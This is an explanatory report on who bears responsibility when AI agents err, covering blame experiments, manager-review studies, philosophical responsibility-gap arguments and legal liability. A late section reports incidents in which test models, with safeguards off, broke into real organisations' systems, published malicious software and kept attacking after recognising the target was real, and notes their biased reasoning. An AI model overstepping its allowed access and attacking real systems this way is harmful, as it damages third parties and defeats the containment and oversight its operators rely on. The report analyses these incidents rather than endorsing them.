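People also tend to judge themselves more leniently than observers would. For *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian ran three preregistered studies in which 1,259 participants judged wrongs involving both a human and an AI. In Bocian and Dong's (2023) summary, participants judged the human more leniently when they imagined being that person, and put more responsibility on the AI. They were also more lenient towards members of their own group than towards outsiders. The bias did not always appear when the outcome was good, which makes sense if people use the AI to excuse bad outcomes.

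The last of the loan studies also compared judgements of oneself and others. It found a similar bias, but no sign that an AI makes it worse:

| Teammate | Responsibility given to oneself | Responsibility given to someone called Jo |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| Human colleague | 45.3 | 55.1 |

People gave themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they gave Jo when the teammate was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was a colleague, so they did not excuse themselves more when working with an AI. Working with the AI also made people accept about 10 points more responsibility than working with a colleague did, so they had at least partly anticipated how observers would react.

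The refund employee will probably make the same mistake if she predicts her manager's reaction from how much she would blame herself. She may be right that she will be blamed more for delegating to an AI than to a human colleague, but still underestimate her share of the blame.

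## How responsibility affects checking after a task is handed over

A check can catch an AI agent's mistake before anyone has to take the blame for it. The employee in the refund case could review a sample of the agent's decisions every afternoon, or approve each payment herself. How carefully she checks depends partly on whether she considers herself responsible for the agent's mistakes.

### The right to approve and the power to decide

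In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss who knows little about a proposal often does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends, if their interests are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss could refuse.

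Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They imagine a finance department where an AI agent called Heath Ledger reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and writes a short memo recommending whether to pay. The agent cannot release the money until a manager signs off. But if the manager reads only the memo, everything she knows about the invoice comes from the agent, so her signature does very little to check its work.

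She might have a good reason to read only the memo. Suppose the refund agent errs on 3% of claims, being blamed for a missed error is as bad for her as 100 units of effort, and checking a claim takes 2 units. Checking is worthwhile only if she would catch more than two thirds of the errors. An employee who would catch 70% therefore checks every claim and leaves fewer than one error per hundred claims, while one who would catch 65% checks none and leaves three. *Delegation and Verification under AI* derives a general result of this kind, in which tiny differences in people's ability to verify an AI's work lead to very different behaviour. In its model, some workers rationally check less than would be good for their employer, even though the AI has made them more likely to succeed at the basic task.

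### Early evidence from a flight simulator

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that accountability made people check a machine more carefully. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that monitored the instruments and was sometimes wrong. They could err by missing a problem the aid had not flagged, or by following a bad instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Accountability for other parts of the job did not have the same benefit.

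Students missed problems because their attention lapsed, but they followed bad instructions because they ignored other information and believed that the aid's judgement was better than theirs. Keeping people alert may therefore not be enough to prevent them from following bad instructions.

The experiment is old and its participants were students, but it suggests that what people are accountable for matters as much as whether they are accountable. If the shop's manager judges the refund employee by how quickly she clears claims, the employee is accountable but still has a reason to skip the checks.

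### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. This could weaken checking if managers start to see the agent as a colleague who is responsible for its own work. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to calling a spreadsheet Steve and eventually deciding that Steve made the mistake. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. People there ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

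Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Those in finance reviewed budgets, and those in human resources reviewed job descriptions.

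All the managers received the same documents, but the stated author varied. A third read that they had produced the documents themselves with an AI tool. The others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 (a third) or a human called Alex (a third).

Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers whose own organisations already listed AI agents on their charts:

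| | AI tool, firms with agents on the chart | Effect of "AI employee", same firms | Effect of "AI employee", other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.015 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | −7.1 points | +1.5 points |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | +22.1 points | −3.1 points |
| Accountability given to oneself | 51% | −9.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Accountability given to the AI | 19% | +8.4 points | +1.7 points |

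The review score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. Its fall of 0.069 is the 16% drop in "error catching" that Wiles presented at MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026). The 22-point rise in requests for another reviewer is a 44% increase. Managers missed nearly two thirds of the errors even with the tool label, so changing the label somewhat worsened checking that was already weak.

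The human label did not have these effects. Managers in the same firms who thought a person had written the drafts checked them at least as well as managers who saw the tool label, and were no more likely to ask for help. So the problem does not seem to be delegation in general. Perhaps managers know how to supervise a junior colleague and how to use a tool, but have no settled habit for an AI that is supposed to be partly each.

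### Passing the work to another reviewer

The rise in requests for another reviewer looks like an attempt to avoid responsibility. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers did not necessarily think the work was good, but felt that "it's already not my job". The AI employee label did not make them more confident in signing off, which also suggests they weren't simply trusting the AI more. Heil writes in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, that the researchers call this a "hot potato" effect. Asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", so it may reduce her share of the blame.

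But the requests were often sensible. Almost every manager wanted another reviewer when there was no penalty for asking, so Wiles and colleagues also tested requests that could win or lose reward tickets. Managers gained three tickets for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Since the average manager in these firms caught only 37%, more of them probably should have asked. When the AI was labeled an employee, managers' requests matched their actual performance better, by about 17 percentage points.

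The experiment did not include the next reviewer, who determines whether the organisation ends up with better documents. That person might find the missed errors, or might assume that the manager had already found them. Psychologists call this kind of problem diffusion of responsibility: people feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), participants heard over an intercom what sounded like another person having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

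In the loan experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, observers assigned a person more of the responsibility when the person's teammate was an AI. Managers with an AI employee may therefore feel less responsible in a situation where others would hold them more responsible.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

This result needs some caution, because researchers who find no overall effect can often find one in some subgroup if they divide the participants in enough ways. Much of the publicity did not mention the division. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consultancy that employs most of the researchers, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*,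 described the effects as if they applied to all participants.

If 23% of the final participants came from firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, this subgroup had only about 60 people for each label, and fewer for the error results, which cover the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents. The researchers also may not have planned to focus on this comparison. Heil writes that it was not the primary one they had registered in advance. The public part of the registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes and a plan to balance the groups by field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI. It does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public.

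Wiles and colleagues did do one important thing right, which was to test whether the label's effect differed between the two kinds of firm. Feier and colleagues' comparison of human and machine delegates lacked a test of this sort. The standard errors in the March 2026 draft of *Putting AI on the Org Chart* imply the following p-values for the difference:

| Outcome | Difference between the two kinds of firm | Approximate p-value |
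|---|---|---|
| Asked for another reviewer | 25 points | 0.004 |
| Review score | −0.084 | 0.03 |
| Accountability given to oneself | −10 points | 0.06 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 7 points | 0.08 |

The increase in requests for review is fairly convincing, because it would remain significant after a standard correction for about a dozen tests. The drop in error detection got most of the attention, but it could easily be due to chance, since it would not remain significant after a correction for two tests. The evidence for a shift in accountability is weaker still.

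Even if the difference is real, the chart may not be the cause. Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but not which firms had AI agents on the chart. Those firms were larger and more often in technology, and the participants who worked there were less senior. The researchers checked whether firm size, the technology industry or daily AI use could explain the pattern, and none did. For accountability, the AI employee label shifted more to the AI in smaller firms than in larger ones, the opposite of what a size explanation would predict. But the draft has no similar check for seniority, and junior managers might react differently to being told they have an AI subordinate.

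The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started" using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers could reasonably check a newer system more carefully. However, that difference should also have affected managers in other firms, where the label made little difference to checking.

It is also unclear whether feeling less responsible caused the weaker checking. Managers divided accountability after finishing the review, so some who had done it badly may have blamed the AI to feel better about it. An experiment could test this by telling half of the managers with an AI employee that they alone would answer for any errors, and seeing whether they checked more carefully than the other half.

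Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper, say the risks are a reason for companies to introduce AI agents carefully rather than avoid them. Wiles advises making one person the owner of each agent. This advice is sensible even without the subgroup result, although the experiment did not test it.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied who was responsible. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online research platform and analysed the responses of the 96 who passed attention checks, with 24 in each of four groups. Each physician was given ten written cases from the national licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and said how confident they were, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis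 and its reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change theirs.

One group of physicians was a control. In the full responsibility group, a statement made the physician responsible for the diagnosis. In the equal group, the physician shared responsibility with the AI's developers. Physicians in the "dynamic" group were reminded about responsibility specifically when they and the AI disagreed.

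| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). The equal group got about one fewer in ten right, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The equal group's confidence matched its accuracy poorly, and that result was statistically significant.

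Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, perhaps because those in the control group already assumed that they were. It also did not make anyone accountable in Bovens's sense, since the physicians did not have to justify a diagnosis to anybody. Skitka and colleagues' students had to answer for their performance, which could explain why accountability helped them. Liu and Wu's trial therefore does not show that real liability has no effect on how carefully physicians check AI.

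Still, the result suggests that managers may not be able to rely on a sentence in a policy to make employees check an AI's work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* notes that organisations often tell employees to "own the outcome" when they use AI. It recommends also teaching them when to question, override or escalate an AI's decision, and giving them a safe way to report near misses.

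The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI more often than the control group and changed more of their diagnoses. All four groups started with similar accuracy, but the equal group ended with the worst and the dynamic group with the best. So the reminders did not work by making physicians more resistant to advice, but they may have helped them tell good advice from bad. Physicians who shared responsibility may have accepted both. The physicians might not have noticed the difference, because both groups found the task less demanding and the collaboration more effective than the other groups did.

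Liu and Wu suggest that diffusion of responsibility explains the equal group's results, but acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The reminders may instead have worked by making physicians pause at the right moment. To separate these explanations, the trial would have needed a group that saw a neutral message, such as "please look at the case again", whenever they disagreed with the AI.

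The small groups are another reason for caution. The 95% confidence interval for the dynamic group's gain in accuracy runs from 4 to 21 percentage points, and an effect this large in a small trial often shrinks in replications. The gap of 0.040 between confidence and accuracy is also surprisingly low. With only ten cases each, luck could easily move a physician's score by 0.1, so even physicians who judged their own ability perfectly would usually show a larger gap. Reminders might also lose their effect after a few hundred cases, as people learn to click past them.

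Another difficulty is that these physicians were taking advice, not delegating. They had their own diagnosis to compare with the AI's, so there was an obvious moment for a reminder. The refund employee can't disagree with the agent about a claim she has never read. The shop would have to find another source of disagreement, for example by checking each refund against the warehouse's record of returned parcels and sending her only the cases that don't match. She would then have a reason to read a dozen claims closely instead of glancing at two hundred.

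### When the delegates are a team of AI agents

AI agents that share a task could also miss checks. Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a team in which one agent reads the claim, another looks for the returned parcel and a third makes the payment. If the instructions do not require any agent to confirm the return before payment, the team could pay a claim that no agent has properly checked.

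The shop could give one agent the explicit job of stopping doubtful payments. This might help, but the employee would still have to answer to her manager for whatever the agent missed.

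## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what an AI agent does

The refund employee may have to answer to her manager for the AI agent's mistakes whether or not she deserves any blame. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame in cases like hers, which would leave a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument that most of the later debate responds to. It has three premises and a conclusion:

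1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular acts of a machine that learns.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns their house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. Likewise, the operator of a more complicated device learns from its manual what it will do, which gives them control over it and therefore responsibility for it.

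A learning machine upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and that anything that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for acts they could not control, but that we cannot realistically give up such machines, so we have to address the gap in both morality and law.

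Unlike the lift, most of today's AI agents do not rewrite themselves during use. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, point out that a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it. Any memory of earlier conversations comes from databases attached to the model. But Matthias's other reasons for the second premise still apply to agents like the refund agent. Nobody can read a neural network's behaviour off its weights, so its makers have to test it and infer what it has learned. Supervision may also be impractical if the machine works too fast or has better information than the supervisor.

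In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to try the designers, the officer who ordered the mission or the machine. He argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold its designers or the officer responsible, and that nobody can punish a machine. An army could still insist on blaming the officer. Sparrow objects that officers would then sometimes be fully responsible for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

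Unlike Matthias, Sparrow concludes that people should not use the machines he discusses. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, because armies owe their enemies at least that much respect and owe grieving relatives an answer. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. Requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because it slows the weapon down. His conclusion rests on what armies owe the people they kill, so it does not extend to refunds, even if his argument about responsibility does.

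### Answering for the risk

People can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park does not know whom it will bite. The refund employee gave the agent a vague policy and let it work unsupervised, so she could have predicted that it would get some claims wrong, though not which ones.

Matthias touches on this reply in two footnotes. In one, he says that knowing how often lifts fail does not guarantee that a given lift will work, so it does not help us decide who is responsible. This sets the standard too high. People who drive cars or prescribe drugs have no guarantee of a safe outcome either, and we still blame them for taking bad risks.

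In the other footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning, but rightly calls this "a different point". Suppose two shops connect the same agent to their payments with the same lack of care, and only one of them loses money. They seem equally to blame for taking the risk. Whether the unlucky shop is also to blame for the loss is an old puzzle about moral luck, and it isn't specific to AI. It arises just as much for two careless drivers when only one of them hits somebody.

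If the deployer took a reasonable risk, there may be nobody to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses Simpson and Müller's argument that this is acceptable. A bridge can collapse even when its engineers take every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates that. Simpson and Müller would tolerate AI failures on similar terms, provided that the technology lowers the total risk, keeps each person's risk as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

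Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that this argument comes close to assuming what it should prove. It depends on a standard of reasonable care, and the dispute is about whether anyone can set one for AI as we do for bridges. An AI system's behaviour also depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users, none of whom has exclusive control. These problems make it hard in practice to tell careful deployers from careless ones, particularly for anyone who has to judge the refund employee, but they don't show that no deployer is careless.

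### Commanders and employers

People in charge of others don't fully control them either. An officer can't foresee everything her soldiers will do, but she can be responsible for what happens when she sends badly trained soldiers on a delicate mission. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. He thinks superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible for such a weapon. Similarly, a manager who gives an untrained temp access to the payment system is partly responsible for the temp's mistakes.

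The obvious reply is that the soldier and the temp are also responsible. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, the officer may be responsible for the training and the orders, but the soldier is responsible for pulling the trigger. If a machine replaces the soldier, the officer's responsibility stays the same, but no one takes on the soldier's.

This reply treats responsibility as a fixed quantity that people have to divide among themselves, which seems wrong. When a storm blows a tree onto a house, nobody thinks that any responsibility is missing. If the machine's act is more like the storm than like the soldier's decision, then replacing the soldier with the machine removes a wrongdoer and leaves no blame for anyone else to take.

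Sparrow's example seems to need someone to blame because the machine appears to decide to kill the prisoners. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that his case rests on an incoherent idea of the weapon as something that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow partly anticipates this objection, suggesting that even very advanced AI would probably fall in a grey area between systems whose behaviour others determine and full moral agents. The argument for a responsibility gap works only if that grey area exists, since the machine must be independent enough that the people behind it are not to blame, but not so independent that it is to blame itself.

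Other critics doubt that there is a gap at all. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility takes several forms, and that people who recognise all of them will not find a gap. Königs (2022) argues more cautiously in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that believers in gaps have not made clear when they occur, or why we should worry about them if they do. The refund case supports his first complaint, because there seems to be a gap if we ask who decided to approve one particular claim, but not if we ask who let an untested agent make payments.

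### Whether a language model could be responsible

Matthias doesn't argue for his third premise, that the machine is not responsible. Keshet (2026) defends it for language models in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that responsible agents must be able to commit themselves to an action and regard it as their own, and that their thoughts must mean something to them. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that they have broken it. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives the wrong figure is faulty rather than mistaken.

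Keshet thinks language models are like a thermometer. A model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is and then picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. This randomness makes the model's actions harder to predict, but it doesn't make them anyone's own, even though the variation may look like choice.

Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett might object that a model has beliefs if treating it that way helps us predict what it does. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system does not show what its states mean to it. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, might say that a system with the right organisation has mental states, whatever it is made of. He replies that similar behaviour does not show that the model owns its outputs as commitments. He also denies that a model's moral arguments commit it to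 anything, since it might defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in the next. People also contradict themselves in this way, but they can feel embarrassed about it.

Keshet's argument is weakest where he infers what a model lacks from how it works. A description of a brain as cells passing signals to each other would not mention reasons or commitments either. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next word of human text. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, was producing such tasks faster than it could vet them. A model that has learned to pursue rewards has not necessarily committed itself to anything, so Keshet's conclusion may still be right, but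 it needs more support than he gives it.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on how models work. He argues that being responsible means having a position in a human practice where other people can challenge what you say, demand reasons and penalise you, and where you bear the consequences. In his view, current language models have no such position, and making them more capable would not give them one. His view of responsibility is close to Bovens's account of accountability.

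Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI this position, so on his view the third premise depends partly on what people decide to do. He also describes an opposing view, that AI could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively defends a version of this opposing view, arguing that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions.

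The comparison with companies suggests that the group using the machine might be responsible. Perhaps no single person at the shop did enough to deserve blame for the wrong refunds, but the shop as a whole had procedures and could have had better ones. If a group can be responsible in its own right, the shop may be responsible even when every individual has an excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less optimistic. They borrow a description of companies and bureaucracies as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick", and think such bodies can create responsibility gaps of their own.

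### What compensation would not settle

Suppose the refund agent refuses a valid claim and the shop later pays the customer in full, with something extra for her trouble. (Whether the law requires this is a separate matter.) Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the payment would affect each of them differently:

| Gap | What is missing | After the shop pays |
|---|---|---|
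| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Remains, but the customer no longer needs a culprit to get her money |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Remains if nobody can say why the agent refused |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision to citizens | Does not apply to a shop, but would remain for a benefits office |
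| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Remains unless the cost makes the shop more careful |

The second and third gaps can arise even when everyone agrees who is to blame. A doctor might accept full responsibility for a diagnosis but be unable to tell the patient why the AI suggested it. In public administration, software has shifted discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention state contractors in the US that could not or would not explain failures in the states' welfare systems.

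The word "gap" fits active responsibility less well. One of their examples is a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that reducing her products' harm to users is not her job. She has neglected a duty, and many people would say she deserves blame for that. The problem is real, but it isn't a case of harm for which no one is responsible.

Blame helps get victims compensated, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that it also expresses justified anger, reinforces shared norms and discourages people from doing the same thing again. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, concentrates on the desire to see a wrongdoer punished. He expects that as robots cause more harm, people will keep looking for someone who deserves punishment and will often find no one. This mismatch is the retribution gap, and compensating victims does not close it. Danaher worries that people will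 punish scapegoats instead, as one would expect from Elish's account of moral crumple zones. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a closely related objection to military robots, that there would be "no appropriate subject of punishment".

The idea of a retribution gap is that people will want to punish someone when an AI causes harm, but nobody will deserve the punishment. The first claim is plausible, since observers in experiments still gave the user considerable blame when the AI had chosen the harmful method itself. The second is true only if the people behind the machine took reasonable care. If they did, it is unclear why society should satisfy the desire to punish. Danaher himself notes that the gap could help people who want to move away from retribution.

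### Whether a gap would be bad

There are practical reasons to worry about gaps in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and that victims may start to feel helpless. But some philosophers argue that gaps can also be good.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, starts from choices in which every option sacrifices something important, such as which of two patients gets a hospital's one intensive care bed. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the answer was obvious, by passing the decision to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing the decision to another person only moves the burden, while passing it to a machine could reduce it, but only if nobody then insists on finding a human to blame.

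One difficulty is that somebody still has to choose the machine and set its criteria. Moving the decision from a doctor at three in the morning to a committee with time to think may well be an improvement, but the committee is then responsible for those criteria. Guilt can also be useful, because a doctor who dreads the choice has a reason to call around for another bed. The person who feels the relief is usually not the one who bears the result, as in the layoff study described earlier.

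Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, make a related argument that does not depend on tragic choices or on guilt. They claim that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person, even if it never troubles them. They conclude that we have some reason to let machines make decisions that carry a high risk of wrongdoing, because fewer people will then become wrongdoers. They accept that the disadvantages of a responsibility gap could outweigh this reason.

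It is probably a weak reason. Suppose a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with a system that wrongly rejects just as many people. The caseworkers' moral records may be cleaner, but the applicants are no better off and have lost someone they could fairly be angry with. Most people would care more about the applicants. The argument also works only if the gap is real. If the office's directors knew that the system would wrongly reject people and bought it anyway, the responsibility has moved from the caseworkers to the directors. Danaher's argument faces the same problem.

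### Taking responsibility voluntarily

If there is a responsibility gap, one proposal for filling it is that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. This seems unconvincing, because agreeing to accept punishment does not make someone guilty of something they could neither foresee nor control.

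Kiener (2022) suggests in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI simply by saying so, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. They can do this before or after the harm occurs. Others can then reasonably expect a response from them about what happened, but being answerable does not mean they deserve blame or punishment.

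In the refund case, the manager could tell the customer that he will answer for the agent's refusal, even though he had never heard of her claim. She would then have someone to question. If he found out what went wrong and told her, that would do a lot to close the gap in moral accountability, without anyone having to pretend that he had made the decision.

The drawback of taking responsibility is that it's voluntary. The people with the most control over a system may decline to answer for it, while someone with very little control may feel unable to refuse. If the shop asked the employee to sign a statement that she "owns" the agent's decisions, it would be using the language of voluntary responsibility to put her in a moral crumple zone. Taking responsibility therefore works best as an addition to whatever blame people already deserve, and a careless company should not get credit for volunteering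 to answer for its own carelessness.

### When test models reached real systems

The premises can be applied to a real case using three reports that Anthropic published between July and September 2026. The first, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three models that broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had a fictional target to break into and was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a testing partner that had built the test environments.

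In the incident that worries Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used access from one of them to get into a security company's database. Nobody had told it to attack that company, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until July that the test environments were connected to the internet. If learning machines create responsibility gaps, this incident should be a good example.

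Anthropic controlled many of the conditions the models worked under, but not their individual steps. It ran them without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its instructions did not say which systems were off limits, and the company later thought that a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. This is similar to the refund employee's mistake of not defining a return.

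Either company could also have checked the connections beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so Matthias's point about machines being too fast to supervise is not much of an excuse. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and had overlooked tests run by outside partners in its work on monitoring.

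It is harder to say what Anthropic could foresee. In September, the company attributed the incidents partly to its models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and their recklessness in pursuit of the task. It had described milder forms of both failings in the safety reports it publishes with its models. But one of its examples comes from Mythos Preview, which was still in training in February, so that warning came too late for the January incident. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how severe the failings were. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no legitimate solution.

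So Anthropic probably could not have predicted that a model would publish malicious software, but it did know that it was telling capable models, with their safeguards off, to break into computers. Its July report says that doing so is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Anyone who accepts this can foresee that a model might attack something real if the containment fails, even without knowing what it would attack or how. A person who runs that risk without checking the containment is in much the same position as the owner of the loose dog.

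Anthropic also accepted a risk when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake based on imperfect information. The choice looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time, and it cannot explain the other incidents, which involved different models.

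Anthropic and Irregular each had chances to prevent the break-ins, so it is hard to say that nobody was responsible. How to divide the responsibility between them is unclear, because most of the public details come from Anthropic, which has not said in its reports who misunderstood whom. Dividing it among individual employees would be even harder, which is another example of the problem of many hands.

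Anthropic is responsible for how it trained Claude Opus 4.7, whatever its evaluation partner Irregular did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with the evaluation supply chain, since Irregular built all four tests. But an open connection cannot explain why the model continued its attack after its written reasoning had correctly identified the target as a real company.

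The incidents also provide some evidence about the third premise. Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the tests and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if every action has prior causes, usually require an agent to respond to reasons. Keshet says that language models do not meet even this condition, because statistical patterns govern what they do. The models' behaviour did change with some facts that would count as reasons for a person, though not reliably.

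It is even less clear whether the models knew what they were doing. In July, Anthropic said the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims about a model's beliefs on what the model had written, and it reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Until someone settles that question, nobody can say whether a model meets the knowledge condition in the first premise.

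It is easier to find a part of the failure that is unexplained than a part for which no one is to blame. Anthropic can explain why the models could reach the internet, but it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Paying the affected organisations would not explain that reasoning. An investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, may help, and Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access.

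Anthropic also wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." This resembles Kiener's proposal but is narrower, since it concerns what the company will do next, and the words "as if" leave open how much of the blame for the break-ins belongs to Anthropic.

Such attacks are now easier to foresee. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the tests in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. But a developer that now puts one of these models in a poorly sealed test can't claim that an attack was unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted who the victim would be.

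## Who is legally liable when an AI agent causes harm

A court can order someone to pay for harm without deciding that they deserve blame for it, so people who disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist can still agree on who should compensate a victim. The law might make a manufacturer pay because it profits from the machine, is best placed to test it, and can spread the cost over all its customers. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) reproduces the recitals that explain the purpose of the EU's new product liability law. They describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk" from modern technology.

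A careless shop may deserve blame even if its AI agent harms nobody, but a court then has no loss to assign.

### How the main doctrines apply to the refund case

The refund agent could cause a loss by paying customers who returned nothing, refusing a valid claim, or promising a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. The doctrines below exist in most common-law countries, though the details vary.

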